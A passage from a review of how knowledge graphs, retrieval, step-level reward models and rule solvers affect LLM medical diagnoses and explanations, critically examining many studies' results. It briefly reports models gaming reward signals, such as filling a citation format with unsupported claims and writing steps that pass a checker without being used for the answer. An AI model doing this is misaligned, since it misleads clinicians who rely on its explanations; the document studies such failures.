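GPT-5.4 chose the treatment scored as correct most often without the graph. Much of the difference comes from the ten scenarios with incomplete evidence. The model identified the lack of evidence with every kind of prompt, but whenever it had material from the graph, it failed to choose the treatment scored as correct. With both kinds of material, these scenarios account for all nine of its errors. Its caution may have been appropriate, and Mumtaz and colleagues point out that benchmark designers have to decide whether to reward such caution.

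In scenarios with several possible pathways, GPT-5.4 chose the expected treatment only 40% of the time when given the causal path alone, compared with 100% when given both kinds of material.

The scores for the causal path are less impressive than they look, because the prompt contained the exact list of identifiers that the scoring program expected. When GPT-5.4 received only the causal path, its precision, recall and F1 were all 0.808, the same as its accuracy in choosing treatments. The share of unsupported claims was the remaining 0.192. The simplest explanation is that the model copied the whole path when it chose the expected treatment and matched none of it otherwise. If so, these measures provide no information beyond the treatment accuracy.

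A copied path is still useful because a reader can check it against its sources, but it doesn't show that the model used the path to choose the treatment. GPT-5.4 chose the expected treatment about 95% of the time without any path, so it could have picked lisinopril from what it learned in training and then attached the supplied statements.

A perturbation test could distinguish between these possibilities. The researchers could supply a path that favours atenolol, or reverse one of the statements, and see whether the model's choice changes. They could also mix the correct path with false ones. If the model cited the correct path, that would at least show that it can tell the correct path from the false ones.

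Citations are also weak evidence that an answer is right. *Enhancing Clinical Decision Support and Differential Diagnosis with Knowledge Graphs* (2026) describes a diagnosis system that cited retrieved material in 94 of 96 answers. A language-model judge gave only 46 answers at least 4 out of 5 on all three of diagnosis, evidence and medical plausibility. The system builds on the output of a separate disease classifier, and the average evidence score was almost the same whether the classification was correct (3.60) or wrong (3.63).

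### Searching for causal language

Ordinary medical text contains many mechanisms that UMLS lacks. Wang, Khatibi and Rahmani (2025), in *MedCoT-RAG*, search research abstracts, textbooks, clinical reference articles and Wikipedia for passages that explain causes. They score each passage d for a question q:

s(d, q) = α · sim(q, d) + β · ψ(d)

The first term measures how similar the passage is to the question. The second, ψ, counts signs of causal explanation, such as "causes" or "leads to", and adjusts for the passage's length. The weights α and β set the balance between the two.

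ψ depends only on the passage's wording, so it can't distinguish a true mechanism from a false one, such as the mistaken kidney rule. A passage with many causal words also gains points even when its mechanism has little to do with the patient.

The prompt contains the five highest-scoring passages and instructions to identify the clinical features, explain their mechanisms, compare possible diagnoses and weigh the evidence. With this method, Llama 3 8B answered 70.1% of MedQA questions correctly, compared with 53.3% when it had neither the passages nor these instructions. Standard medical retrieval with ordinary step-by-step reasoning reached 60.6%.

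No experiment combines the causal search with an ordinary prompt, or the four-part prompt with an ordinary search, so the results can't show whether the search or the prompt produced the gain.

The paper gives even less evidence about the explanations. It describes them as more interpretable and closer to clinical reasoning, based on "qualitative inspection", and reports no ratings. The four-part prompt would make almost any answer look more like a doctor's reasoning, even if its steps were wrong.

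### Learning explanations from case reports

*Towards Explainable Diagnosis* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduced SEKAD, which stores knowledge in a form designed for explanations. Each entry contains a finding, a diagnosis and a sentence explaining how they are connected.

To build these entries, a language model extracts findings and diagnoses from published case reports. It searches medical texts for an explanation of each pair, then checks the explanation against the case and against texts it didn't use in the first search. In one example, a man with high blood pressure is dizzy, and the first search suggests that poorly controlled blood pressure is the cause. The second search finds that blood-pressure drugs can cause dizziness by lowering the pressure too far, so SEKAD rejects the entry. The same kind of check might raise the possibility that amlodipine had caused the 74-year-old's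 swelling.

When SEKAD diagnoses a patient, it searches its entries once to compare candidate diseases and again for decisive evidence about the leading one. Only entries that match the patient's findings go into the explanation.

Huang and colleagues tested SEKAD on DiReCT, the hospital notes that Wang and colleagues annotated. In their main result, 76.9% of the observations that both the system and the physicians cited had matching explanations, up from 64.5% in the best earlier result. The earlier result came from GPT-4 and the new one from DeepSeek-R1, but the change of model doesn't explain the improvement, because DeepSeek-R1 scored 61.5% with DiReCT's own method and guideline summaries. When all observations cited by either the system or the physicians are counted, SEKAD scored only 31.6%, up from 22.2%, because it and the physicians often chose different findings.

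The researchers also kept SEKAD's diagnostic procedure and replaced its knowledge base with other sources, using DeepSeek-V3:

| Knowledge source | Correct final diagnosis | Matching explanations, shared observations | Matching explanations, all observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEKAD's own entries | 65.3% | 0.759 | 0.312 |
| DiReCT's guideline summaries | 65.3% | 0.611 | 0.255 |
| Passages from medical texts | 61.1% | 0.547 | 0.233 |
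| PrimeKG, a medical knowledge graph | 69.4% | 0.478 | 0.198 |

PrimeKG led to the most correct diagnoses and the worst explanations. All of SEKAD's accuracy figures are multiples of 1/72, which suggests that Huang and colleagues tested it on 72 of the 511 notes, so PrimeKG's lead in accuracy would be only three patients. The gap in explanation scores is much larger, probably in part because a graph can link a finding to a disease without stating the reasoning between them. SEKAD's sentences also resemble the physicians' written rationales, which may have raised their scores from the judge, Llama-3.1-8B.

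Checking each entry against a second set of texts improved the explanations more than the diagnoses. Without this check, the share of matching explanations for shared observations fell from 73.1% to 56.8%, while the number of correct diagnoses fell by one. The full system's score here is almost three points lower than in the table above, so small differences between versions may not be meaningful.

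Huang and colleagues also sorted the errors in 100 cases by hand, comparing SEKAD with ordinary step-by-step reasoning:

| Result for each explanation | Step-by-step reasoning | SEKAD |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 9.3% | 27.1% |
| Incomplete | 31.6% | 13.2% |
| Contains extra reasons | 29.7% | 36.5% |
| Supports the wrong intermediate diagnosis | 23.8% | 20.7% |
| Medically false | 4.4% | 1.5% |
| Contradicts the patient's notes | 1.1% | 1.0% |

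The extra knowledge mostly filled gaps in the explanations. The explanations rarely contradicted the notes even without it, and adding it hardly changed how often they did. In one contradiction, the model cited fever as a sign of heart failure in a patient whose temperature was 98.1°F (36.7°C), which is normal.

An extra reason can be true but add little independent support for the diagnosis. For the same patient, a model cited a diuretic as evidence of heart failure because doctors often prescribe it for that condition. The prescription is a useful clue, but like the "Heart failure clinic" heading, it mainly shows what another doctor already believed.

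SEKAD's explanations were also slightly less coherent, according to a language-model judge. On published diagnostic challenges from the medical journal *JAMA*, the judge gave them 4.74 out of 5 for coherence, compared with 4.95 for DeepSeek-V3's ordinary step-by-step answers. SEKAD chose the right diagnosis more often, in 77.1% of cases compared with 71.1%. Huang and colleagues attribute its lower coherence to having to incorporate outside information, which ordinary reasoning doesn't have to do.

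SEKAD diagnosed about six fewer of the 72 patients correctly without its knowledge base, so its entries probably influenced some diagnoses. The experiments didn't remove individual entries, so they don't show whether the entries in an explanation helped decide the diagnosis.

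## When added medical knowledge helps, changes nothing or does harm

SEKAD's knowledge base improved its explanations more than its diagnoses. In other studies, added medical facts changed almost nothing or led to more errors. The effect depends largely on whether the facts are already encoded in the model and whether the search finds the ones needed for the case.

### Facts the model already knows

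In *Knowledge-Graph Grounding Helps LLMs Only for Out-of-Training Knowledge*, Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026) tested four OpenAI models on 150 to 200 MedQA questions, with and without facts from the knowledge graph PrimeKG. They supplied the facts in two ways. In the simpler one, a program searched the graph for matches to the question and put the neighbouring facts in the prompt. In the other, GPT-4.1 wrote queries for the graph, and 82% of the queries returned something.

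| Model | No graph | Simple search | Written queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 71.3% | 69.3% | 72.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 82.7% | 79.3% | 82.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7% | 91.3% | 92.0% |

The graph never changed accuracy by more than 3.4 points. The margin of error was 4 to 7 points, so the test could have missed a small benefit or harm. A pilot with eight questions had shown a clear trend, from a 25-point gain for the weakest model to a 12.5-point loss for the strongest, but the trend disappeared with 200 questions.

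The researchers then invented drugs, diseases and symptoms that could not have appeared in any model's training data. Without the graph, the models answered 21% to 23% of the questions correctly, about what guessing among four options would achieve. With it, they answered 99% to 100% correctly. In a related test with invented facts, a program with no language model looked up the answers and got every one right. The large gain therefore shows that a model can use a supplied fact it did not learn in training, but not that it can combine several facts into a diagnosis.

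Mandarapu and Kunkunuru build the graph engine they tested, so they have an interest in the large gain, but they report the lack of benefit on MedQA just as plainly. They scored only the chosen answers, so neither result shows whether the explanations improved.

A new fact can still be easy to guess. The researchers asked about 13 drugs that US regulators approved in 2026, and the models chose the right drug about 84% of the time without help. Drug names often reveal the type of drug, as "-penem" does for certain antibiotics. The clearest exception was pivekimab sunirine, a treatment for a rare blood cancer, which the models got right in one of twelve attempts.

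This suggests that a link from heart attack to heart failure would add little for the 74-year-old, because any current model has already learned it. The model has the results of her last heart scan and the list of tests her hospital requires only if someone supplies them.

Weaker models have more to gain from a knowledge graph, if the graph suits the task. *A Pilot Empirical Study on When and How to Use Knowledge Graphs* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested six ways of adding graph facts to questions from a Chinese medical examination. The small model Qwen1.5-7B answered 60.1% correctly by itself and between 63.7% and 74.6% with a specialised graph. With a graph that covered only part of the required knowledge, five of the six methods lowered its score, to 53.0% at worst. The specialised graph also raised the score of the much larger Qwen2-72B, from 81.8% to as much as 88.1%, so such facts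 aren't always redundant for strong models.

Some gains that researchers credit to UMLS may have little to do with its content. Zeng and colleagues retrained QA-GNN, a 2021 system that processes UMLS facts as a graph alongside the text of a question. It answered 37.5% to 38.7% of MedQA questions correctly with six different selections of UMLS content, and 37.4% with a graph that contained only two placeholder chemicals, serine and ethanol. A similar system, GreaseLM, did slightly worse with the placeholder graph (36.7%) than with any real one (37.7% to 39.3%). Both systems are far weaker than current models, but newer studies could easily repeat the comparison with a placeholder graph.

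### Consulting SNOMED CT only when unsure

If most added facts are redundant, it makes sense to look them up only when the model is uncertain. Ranjan, Tilaganji and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Verification*, tested this idea on 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MedReason, a medical data set, in four steps:

1. The model writes out its reasoning about the question without choosing an answer.
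2. It judges each option separately against that reasoning, as "true", "false" or "unknown".
3. If any option is "unknown", a program retrieves SNOMED CT definitions and synonyms for that option.
4. The model judges all the options again.

GPT-5.5's share of correct verdicts rose from 92.0% to 96.2%. Counted by question, its accuracy rose from 82.9% to 92.5%.

Definitions and synonyms can clarify what an option means, but they aren't causal links. They might explain that "dyspnoea" means breathlessness, but not how a damaged heart produces it. Adding them can therefore improve a multiple-choice answer without giving the model a chain of causes to cite.

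SNOMED CT may also have contributed less to the gain than the totals suggest. GPT-5.5 judged only 95 of the 3,996 options "unknown", and the second round corrected 64 of them. These corrections account for 1.6 of the 4.2 points gained. The rest came from options for which the program had retrieved nothing.

A definition of one option could help the model judge the others, as Ranjan and colleagues suggest. But the printed prompt for the second round also tells the model to compare all the options and states that exactly one is correct, neither of which the first round did. These additions could themselves improve the model's answers.

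The researchers tried to separate these explanations by repeating the second round without SNOMED CT on 100 questions. Accuracy rose only from 91.8% to 92.0%, a single corrected option, and they conclude that SNOMED CT produced most of the gain. The control is too small to settle this, because at the rate in the full experiment, only about ten of the 100 questions would contain an "unknown" option and enter the second round. The researchers also don't specify whether the control used the new prompt or the old one.

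The published counts don't fit the procedure either. DeepSeek-R1 labelled 14 options "unknown", which should have sent at most 14 questions, with about 56 options, to the second round. But its accuracy rose by 2.3 points, or about 92 more options judged correctly. Either the second round covered more questions than the paper describes, or some of the counts are wrong. Running the same prompt on every question, with the right definitions and then with unrelated ones, would show more clearly whether the definitions help.

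### Irrelevant facts in the prompt

The most detailed evidence of harm comes from searches of ordinary medical text, which have many of the same problems as searches of an ontology. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025), 18 medical experts made 80,482 judgements about 200 medical questions, the passages a search found for each question, and the models' answers.

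Only 21.8% of the top 16 passages contained information that a good answer needed. For 31% of the questions, none of the 16 did. When GPT-4o was given the passages, the share of its answers that were factually correct fell from 68% to 62%.

Even passages from a good source can distract a model. In *Medical large language models are easily distracted* (Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues, 2025), adding passages from a standard internal medicine textbook changed accuracy on MedQA by between −10.3 and +1.9 points, depending on the model. The researchers also added irrelevant sentences to the questions, which lowered accuracy by up to 17.9%. One question described a confused man who smelled of alcohol, and the added sentence said that a friend of his aunt carried sweets for her low blood sugar. GPT-4o diagnosed the man with low blood sugar and cited the sweets as evidence.

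Distracting text lowers accuracy less in more recent models, but a small drop in accuracy can hide more serious effects. Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, gave 34 models 200 radiology questions with a short, relevant explanation written by a clinician. Adding one distracting sentence lowered average accuracy from 94.1% to 92.5% and raised the rate of wrong answers that could seriously harm a patient from 2.6% to 3.5%, an increase of about a third.

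Irrelevant facts may do little damage when the necessary fact is also in the prompt. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026) reports that, in experiments on general-knowledge graphs, accuracy hardly changed when about half of the supplied facts came from the wrong source. Replacing the right facts with the wrong ones lowered accuracy from 57.9% to 0.5% under strict instructions about using the facts, and from 62.7% to 23.1% under looser instructions.

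The medical experts found a milder form of the same problem. When the search missed the evidence for an essential point, Llama-3.1-8B included that point 39.4% of the time, compared with 46.7% when it answered without passages. The passages seem to have made it leave out points it could have produced without them. If a search for "swollen legs" returns 16 passages about heart failure, the model may fail to mention amlodipine for the same reason.

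### Facts about the wrong concept

A search can also return accurate information about the wrong subject. In the study by Kim and colleagues, someone asked whether poison ivy is contagious. The search returned passages about Poison Ivy, the comic-book character, and Llama-3.1-8B used them in its answer.

Matching text with UMLS concepts produces many errors that are less obvious. Zeng and colleagues checked 219 links between the answer options of ten MedQA questions and UMLS concepts. Only 35.6% of MetaMap's links and 46.7% of those from scispaCy, a widely used alternative, were correct. Some of the others were just too general, but 39% of MetaMap's links and 34% of scispaCy's were wrong. MetaMap found at least one correct concept for every option, so a later step could in principle discard the rest.

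These figures don't measure how often a wrong concept leads to a wrong answer. Strong models sometimes notice that the concept is wrong. In a question about the best X-ray view for a perforated bowel, Ranjan and colleagues' program matched the option "left lateral" to a dental term for a gap between the teeth. GPT-5.5 wrote that the definition appeared to be wrong and answered correctly without it.

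A mismatch is harder to notice when the retrieved fact looks relevant. *Retrieval Augmented Large Language Model System for Comprehensive Drug Contraindications* (2025) describes a system whose knowledge base contains only reasons not to give a drug. In one category, the system found such reasons for five pairs that were safe. A graph that lists only findings that support each disease could mislead a model similarly, because almost any search would return something in favour of the diagnosis.

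Errors in the relation between two concepts may do even more damage. *GraphMed-LT* (2025) describes a system that keeps a graph of what the patient has said. The researchers corrupted 20% of the concepts, then 20% of the relations, and in another test added false facts from outside. Corrupted relations lowered accuracy most. The added facts lowered it least, partly because the system labels outside knowledge separately from the patient's statements. That labelling would be worth copying in prompts, which often place retrieved facts next to the patient's notes.

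### General facts that override the patient's details

A retrieved fact can be true and concern the right disease but still distract the model from the details of the patient's case, because guidelines and ontologies describe typical cases. For example, if every added fact connects swollen legs with heart failure, the model may be more likely to overlook the date on which a 74-year-old patient started amlodipine, a drug that can also cause leg swelling.

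*Position* (2026), a paper on the use of treatment outcomes in medical AI, argues that grounding in guidelines can make reasoning defensible without making it accurate. It illustrates this with a published case of a heart patient whose symptoms looked like disease but were side effects of medicines. The physician treated the symptoms successfully by reducing the number of pills, which an AI system's plan did not try to do. One case can't show how often this happens.

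The nearest measurement comes from *RxEval* (2026), a test of prescribing decisions that involves no ontology. Two Gemini models chose a drug to which the patient had a recorded allergy in 137 cases. When the researchers repeated the allergy list at the end of the prompt, the models avoided the error in 117 of those cases. Some of these errors might have disappeared on a second attempt anyway, but the size of the change suggests that the models had overlooked the allergy in a long prompt. Ontology facts make prompts longer, so repeating the patient's key details after them seems sensible.

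*Retrieval-augmented systems can be dangerous medical communicators* (Wong, Ali and colleagues, 2025) argues that answers can be literally accurate and still mislead patients by leaving out context or important sources. In one example found by Kim and colleagues, GPT-4o called 400 mg the safest single dose of ibuprofen, citing a study that had used that dose but had not examined its safety.

### Sources added to a finished conclusion

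Added knowledge may also change only the wording of an explanation. A model that has already produced a diagnosis of heart failure can then cite whichever supplied facts fit it, as GPT-5.4 may have done with the treatment paths of Mumtaz and colleagues.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested a model on non-medical questions based on Wikipedia and found that roughly one citation in seven pointed to a source the model had not used for its answer. Such a source may still support the answer, in which case a reader who checks it would find nothing wrong.

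*MedAgent-R1* (2026) reports a related failure in a medical model rewarded only for correct answers. The model kept the required format of numbered evidence but filled it with claims from memory, and 31.8% of its claims had no citation or cited something that didn't support them. This figure measures whether sources support the claims, but it doesn't show whether the model used those sources.

A model that doesn't cite the added text may still have used it. GPT-5.5 corrected 59 "unknown" options after a plausible SNOMED CT lookup, but it referred to the retrieved text in only 14 of those cases. In the other 45, the definition might have helped without being mentioned, or the model might have reached the same verdict without it.

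Models can also misinterpret UMLS relations. *GraphMERT* (2025) reports that a language model replaced the relations' defined meanings with looser ones, even after being given several examples. An explanation can therefore label a connection "due to" when it does not meet the UMLS definition of that relation.

### Ranking and filtering

An early remedy was to rank the facts and keep only the best. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *KG-Rank*, look up the direct neighbours of each medical term in UMLS, which can number in the thousands. A program ranks these facts by their similarity to the question, and one of its methods also penalises repetition:

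score = similarity to the question − w × average similarity to the facts already chosen

The weight w grows with each fact the program chooses. Suppose it has chosen "heart failure causes leg swelling" for the 74-year-old, and w is now 0.5. A reworded version of that fact has a similarity of 0.78 to the question and 0.90 to the chosen fact, so it scores 0.78 − 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.33. "Amlodipine causes leg swelling" has similarities of 0.60 and 0.30, so it scores 0.60 − 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.45. The program chooses the amlodipine fact, although it is less similar to the question. A second model, trained on medical searches, then re-ranks the results.

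Adding ranked facts raised GPT-4's ROUGE-L score, which measures overlap with a reference answer, from 23.0 to 27.2 on 96 biology questions. The gains on three medical sets were smaller, between 0.6 and 2.6 points. Yang and colleagues didn't test unranked facts, so we can't tell how much the ranking contributed. Re-ranking added at most 1.3 points to the simplest method.

In one example, about a man with acute kidney and liver failure, Llama 2 recommended 1.6 to 2.2 grams of protein per kilogram of body weight a day without KG-Rank and 0.8 to 1.0 with it. The researchers consider the lower range correct, but the right amount depends on details missing from the question, such as whether he is on dialysis. They planned to add physicians' evaluations later.

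Kim and colleagues trained a filter on their experts' judgements to remove irrelevant passages. They also had the model reason about the case before searching, so that the search could use more specific terms. The table shows how accuracy on 1,278 diagnostic challenges from *JAMA* changed, compared with the same model without retrieval:

| Model | Ordinary retrieval | Better search and filter |
|---|---|---|
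| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.3 points | +5.0 points |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −0.7 points | +3.5 points |
| GPT-4o | −2.2 points | +2.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | −5.0 points | −1.0 point |

The filter helped every model, but for GPT-5.4 it undid only most of the harm from retrieval. The cases are published, so a strong model may already know most of what the search could find. Retrieval could still help it with a new guideline or a patient's own records, which this experiment didn't test.

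When a model reasons before it searches, the search can also reinforce an early mistake. In one child's case, the model first proposed parvovirus, searched for that and missed the evidence for the correct diagnosis, the tick-borne infection ehrlichiosis. One version of KG-Rank has the same weakness because it writes a provisional answer and then looks for facts that resemble it. Searching for at least two competing diagnoses would reduce the risk.

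The radiology study suggests that retrieval could become much better. The clinicians' short explanations raised average accuracy from 73.5% to 94.1%, while an ordinary search of a radiology reference site raised it only to 76.0%. The clinicians knew the correct answers when they wrote, so no search could be expected to match them, but the gap shows that most of the models could use the right evidence when they had it.

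### Better diagnoses, better explanations and easier checking

Grounding, which researchers often describe as making medical AI more reliable, can change three things: the diagnosis, the accuracy of the explanation, and how easily a doctor can check that explanation. If added facts lead a model to replace a diagnosis of asthma with the correct one, heart failure, the diagnosis is better even if the explanation still contains the mistaken kidney rule. If the facts correct that rule but leave the diagnosis alone, the explanation is more accurate. If grounding only attaches a source to each link, a doctor can check the links more easily, but some of them may still be false.

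Most studies measure the diagnosis or the chosen answer:

| Study | Diagnosis or answer | Correctness of the explanation | Ease of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandarapu and Kunkunuru | Measured | Not measured | Not measured |
| Ranjan and colleagues | Measured | Not measured | Not measured |
| Yang and colleagues | Overlap with reference answers | GPT-4 judged the factual accuracy of answers | Not measured |
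| Gao and colleagues (DR.KNOWS) | Measured | Two medical professionals rated it | Not measured |
| Huang and colleagues (SEKAD) | Measured | Compared with physicians' reasons | Not measured |
| Kim and colleagues | Measured | Experts judged individual statements | Experts judged whether cited passages were relevant |

DocCHA's comparison of weights belongs with the studies that measured only answers, despite its conclusion about quality.

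Readers can miss important differences even in the first column. In the radiology study, a system that searched in several steps raised accuracy from 73.5% to 78.1%, but the share of answers that were wrong, potentially harmful and highly consistent across repeated runs stayed at 8.0%.

Added knowledge can also make a model's diagnoses more accurate but its explanations less factual. On 45 of the *JAMA* cases, ordinary retrieval raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 60.0% to 64.4%, while the share of its statements that were factual fell from 88.8% to 87.4%. The gain in accuracy is only two cases, so chance could easily explain it. SEKAD's results with PrimeKG are stronger evidence that diagnoses and explanations don't always improve together.

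There is the least evidence on how easy the explanations are to check. Even with the better search and filter, experts judged 36.3% of the cited passages irrelevant, so a doctor who followed the citations would often find no support for the claim. None of the six studies measured how long doctors took to check an explanation or how many of its errors they found.

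## Training on verified steps and deriving the diagnosis by rule

Developers can also build checking into the system, either by training a model on explanations whose steps have passed a check or by having a program derive the diagnosis from explicit rules. In the second approach, the language model only reads the notes and puts the result into words.

### Turning answers into graph-based chains

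*MedReason* (Wu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) introduced a collection of medical questions with explanations for training models. Ranjan and colleagues later used some of the questions as a test. To write the explanations, the researchers combined GPT-4o with the knowledge graph PrimeKG:

1. GPT-4o lists the medical terms in the question and in the correct answer.
2. A program matches each term with a concept in the graph. It looks for an exact match, then for a concept with a similarity above 0.85, and otherwise lets GPT-4o choose from the closest candidates.
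3. The program finds the shortest paths from each concept in the question to each concept in the answer, and GPT-4o keeps up to three paths per pair.
4. GPT-4o writes an explanation from the question, the answer and the paths.
5. GPT-4o answers the question again using the explanation. If the answer is wrong, the researchers discard the explanation.

In one case, a path leads from difficulty walking through ataxia (poor coordination) to medulloblastoma, a brain tumour. The matching also lost a clue by turning swelling of both optic discs, a sign of high pressure inside the skull, into "abnormality of the optic disc".

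The prompt for these explanations gives GPT-4o the answer but tells it to write as if it were working independently, without mentioning the answer or the paths. The prompt also lets it ignore the paths if none seems relevant, so some explanations may not use the graph.

The last filter kept 32,682 of 45,725 explanations. It removed those that didn't lead to the right answer, but an explanation with a false step could still pass if its conclusion was right.

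Training Llama 3.1 8B on MedReason's graph-based explanations raised its average score across several medical tests from 45.8% to 51.2%. Training it instead on explanations that GPT-4o had written for the model HuatuoGPT-o1, without a graph, raised the average to 49.9%. On MedQA, training on the explanations without a graph led to a higher score, 70.2% compared with 68.4%. The two collections also differ in size and in their questions, so the graph may not be the reason for either difference.

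Doctors in seven specialties compared explanations from the two collections and preferred MedReason's in every specialty. But a model trained on good explanations can still write bad ones. In one of the paper's examples, the question is which change of medicine would best control blood sugar in a woman with diabetes who feels full early and vomits food hours after eating. The model trained on MedReason correctly adds dapagliflozin, and the paper labels its reasoning "accurate".

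However, the explanation puts three drugs in the wrong classes. For example, it describes semaglutide as blocking the GLP-1 receptor, which the drug activates. It also cites high LDL cholesterol, which the question as printed doesn't mention. HuatuoGPT-o1 classifies the same drugs correctly and detects that the woman's stomach empties too slowly, but it chooses the wrong drug.

### Rewarding single steps

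A filter that checks only the final answer will keep letting such errors through. *MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a constructed example in which a chain includes a made-up blood test result, relies on it in later steps and still reaches the right diagnosis, a tumour called an immature teratoma.

A process reward model scores each step separately. Yun, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Med-PRM*, trained one to read a question, passages from medical sources and an explanation, and to predict a plus or minus sign after each step. The score of step i is the probability of a plus, relative to both signs:

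rᵢ = p(+) / (p(+) + p(−))

The score of the whole chain is that of its weakest step:

R = min(r₁, r₂, … r_K)

This avoids the main weakness of DocCHA's average, which was 0.83 for a chain with four good links and one false one. If the good links scored 0.95 and the false one 0.05, R would be 0.05.

Training requires a label yᵢ for every step, 1 if it is sound and 0 if it is faulty, and minimises this sum:

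loss = −Σ [yᵢ ln rᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − rᵢ)]

A faulty step with a score of 0.9 adds 2.3 to the loss, while one with a score of 0.1 adds only 0.1.

Earlier methods obtained the labels by having a model finish the chain many times from each step and counting how often it reached the right answer. On a hard question, a sound first step can look faulty because the model goes wrong later. For Med-PRM, Gemini 2.0 Flash labelled the steps after reading passages from clinical guidelines, textbooks and other references. On hard questions, its labels correlated with those of human experts at 0.71, compared with 0.31 to 0.34 for the earlier methods. The comparison covered only six questions, three of them hard.

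The labels measure agreement with the correct answer as well as with guidelines, because Gemini was also given that answer and told to give a 0 if the explanation didn't match it.

The finished reward model isn't given the answer, and it can catch errors that a search for matching links might miss. In one example, the explanation attributes excess amniotic fluid in a pregnancy to a blockage in the fetus's urethra. A retrieved passage states that this blockage causes too little fluid, and the scores drop sharply at that step. UMLS might well link the two concepts without showing the direction of the effect.

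### Choosing among 64 chains

Yun and colleagues used the scores mainly to choose among 64 chains for the same question. In a weighted vote, each chain adds its score R to the total for its answer. Suppose three chains for the 74-year-old woman give heart failure as the answer, with scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2, and two give amlodipine, with scores of 0.8 and 0.7. Heart failure wins a majority vote, but amlodipine wins the weighted vote by 1.5 to 0.7.

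The researchers also trained Llama 3.1 8B on its high-scoring chains. The table shows its accuracy on MedQA before and after:

| How the answer is chosen | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| One chain, on average | 68.8% | 67.2% |
| Majority vote among 64 chains | 74.9% | 75.0% |
| Highest-scoring of 64 chains | 77.0% | 76.8% |
| Weighted vote among 64 chains | 78.2% | 79.2% |

Ordinary voting accounts for almost two-thirds of the gain from 68.8% to 78.2%. Training on high-scoring chains didn't improve accuracy when the model answered only once, so the benefit came from choosing better among many attempts.

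Zheng and colleagues tested Med-PRM and other step checkers on 6,500 questions, each with a sound chain and one into which they had inserted errors. Physicians reviewed the labels. The score in the table averages the F1 for finding faulty steps and the F1 for finding sound ones:

| Checker | Faulty steps caught | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Med-PRM | 83.8% | 56.1 |
| GPT-5.4, with instructions only | 79.0% | 75.4 |
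| Qwen3-8B, trained on similar chains | 75.7% | 86.6 |

Med-PRM caught the most errors of the three but also flagged many sound steps. A doctor who kept seeing false alarms might start to ignore its warnings.

Although Qwen3-8B was trained on the same kinds of artificial error, it caught only 53% of missing prerequisites and 69% of missing safety checks, compared with 97.5% of wrong numbers. Like claim-by-claim checkers, it had the most trouble detecting what the chain left out.

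When Zheng and colleagues used this model's scores for weighted voting, accuracy was only 0.24 to 1.10 points higher than with an ordinary majority vote. A checker can therefore be much better at finding faulty steps than at improving the answer.

### What 98% of preferences can show

*Knowledge Graph Augmented Large Language Models for Disease Prediction* (Wang, Vinh and colleagues, 2025) applies a method much like MedReason's to hospital records. A model predicts whether a particular disease will appear in the diagnosis codes of a patient's next visit, given the codes of the current one. GPT-4o wrote explanations from PrimeKG paths and the known outcome, and the researchers kept those that reached the right conclusion. They then trained small models on explanations for 400 or 1,000 visits.

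A professor of medicine and an MD/PhD student compared explanations from the trained Llama model with those from the same model before training. They preferred the trained model's explanation for clarity in 96.5% of the 115 cases, for its choice of evidence in 94.8% and for correctness in 98.3%.

These figures can't show how much the graph helped, because the untrained model had neither the graph nor the training. GPT-4o's prompt also included detailed advice, such as to distinguish chronic conditions from temporary ones, and training on GPT-4o's explanations could have taught the model to follow that advice without any graph.

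The raters also saw what had happened to each patient. The trained model's predictions were right about 85% of the time and the untrained model's 47%, so the raters may often have been choosing between a right prediction and a wrong one. Both raters assessed the same 55 cases to measure their agreement, but the paper has symbols where the results should be.

A model trained on explanations written without the graph would have been a fairer comparison. Wang and colleagues trained one but report results only for its predictions. It was slightly more accurate than the model with the graph (86.1% compared with 85.4%) but worse at ranking patients by risk. Its AUROC, the chance that a patient who gets the disease receives a higher risk score than one who doesn't, was 0.66, compared with 0.70 for the model with the graph.

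### Training a model to explain its doubts

Training on explanations that always reach a firm conclusion may teach a model to reach one even when the evidence is insufficient. In *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained four open models to recognise when a patient's notes don't meet the diagnostic criteria and to explain why. For example, chest pain and breathlessness may come from a heart attack or Takotsubo cardiomyopathy, a temporary weakening of the heart. If the notes contain no images of the coronary arteries, the model should report that the diagnosis is uncertain.

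Before training, the models recognised such uncertainty with at most 6% accuracy. The trained versions, called ConfiDx, reached 59% to 66%, but explained the uncertainty with only 21% to 25% accuracy. The explanation matters because, for the 74-year-old, "there is no ultrasound of her heart" would be much more useful than "the diagnosis is uncertain".

Training also raised diagnostic accuracy, which had been about 20%, by at least two-thirds of that figure. On diseases that were not in the training data, ConfiDx diagnosed 26% to 29% of cases correctly and recognised uncertainty with an average accuracy of 47%. It had therefore learned something general about applying criteria, but a doctor still needed to check its conclusions.

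### Better steps that the answer may not need

A model can learn to write steps that pass a checker without using them to reach its answer. *Critique of impure reason*, an *eLife* review of medical reasoning, cites two findings consistent with this. Clinicians found cases in which DeepSeek-R1's reasoning supported one answer but the model chose another. In a study of Med-R1, a model for medical images, versions trained to answer without intermediate steps were more accurate than those trained to write them.

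Perturbation tests on other reasoning models can't settle the matter for a newly trained one, so developers would have to repeat them after training.

*Beyond Outcome Verification* describes training in which fixed rules check every step. The task is to judge the risk of bias in medical studies, where guidelines define the questions and how to reach a verdict. Compared with training that rewarded only the verdict, this method made the steps agree much more closely with the final verdict and raised F1 by 6.5%. A model can still write steps that agree with a verdict it reached in another way. But where rules can check every step, a program may also be able to use those rules to reach the verdict.

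### Deriving a diagnosis from two rules

Early medical expert systems such as MYCIN applied explicit rules. *Critique of impure reason* proposes combining this approach with a language model. The language model extracts diagnostic rules from clinical guidelines, and a symbolic solver, a program that applies rules mechanically, uses them to diagnose the patient. The solver records every rule it applies.

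Two simplified rules show how this might work for the 74-year-old:

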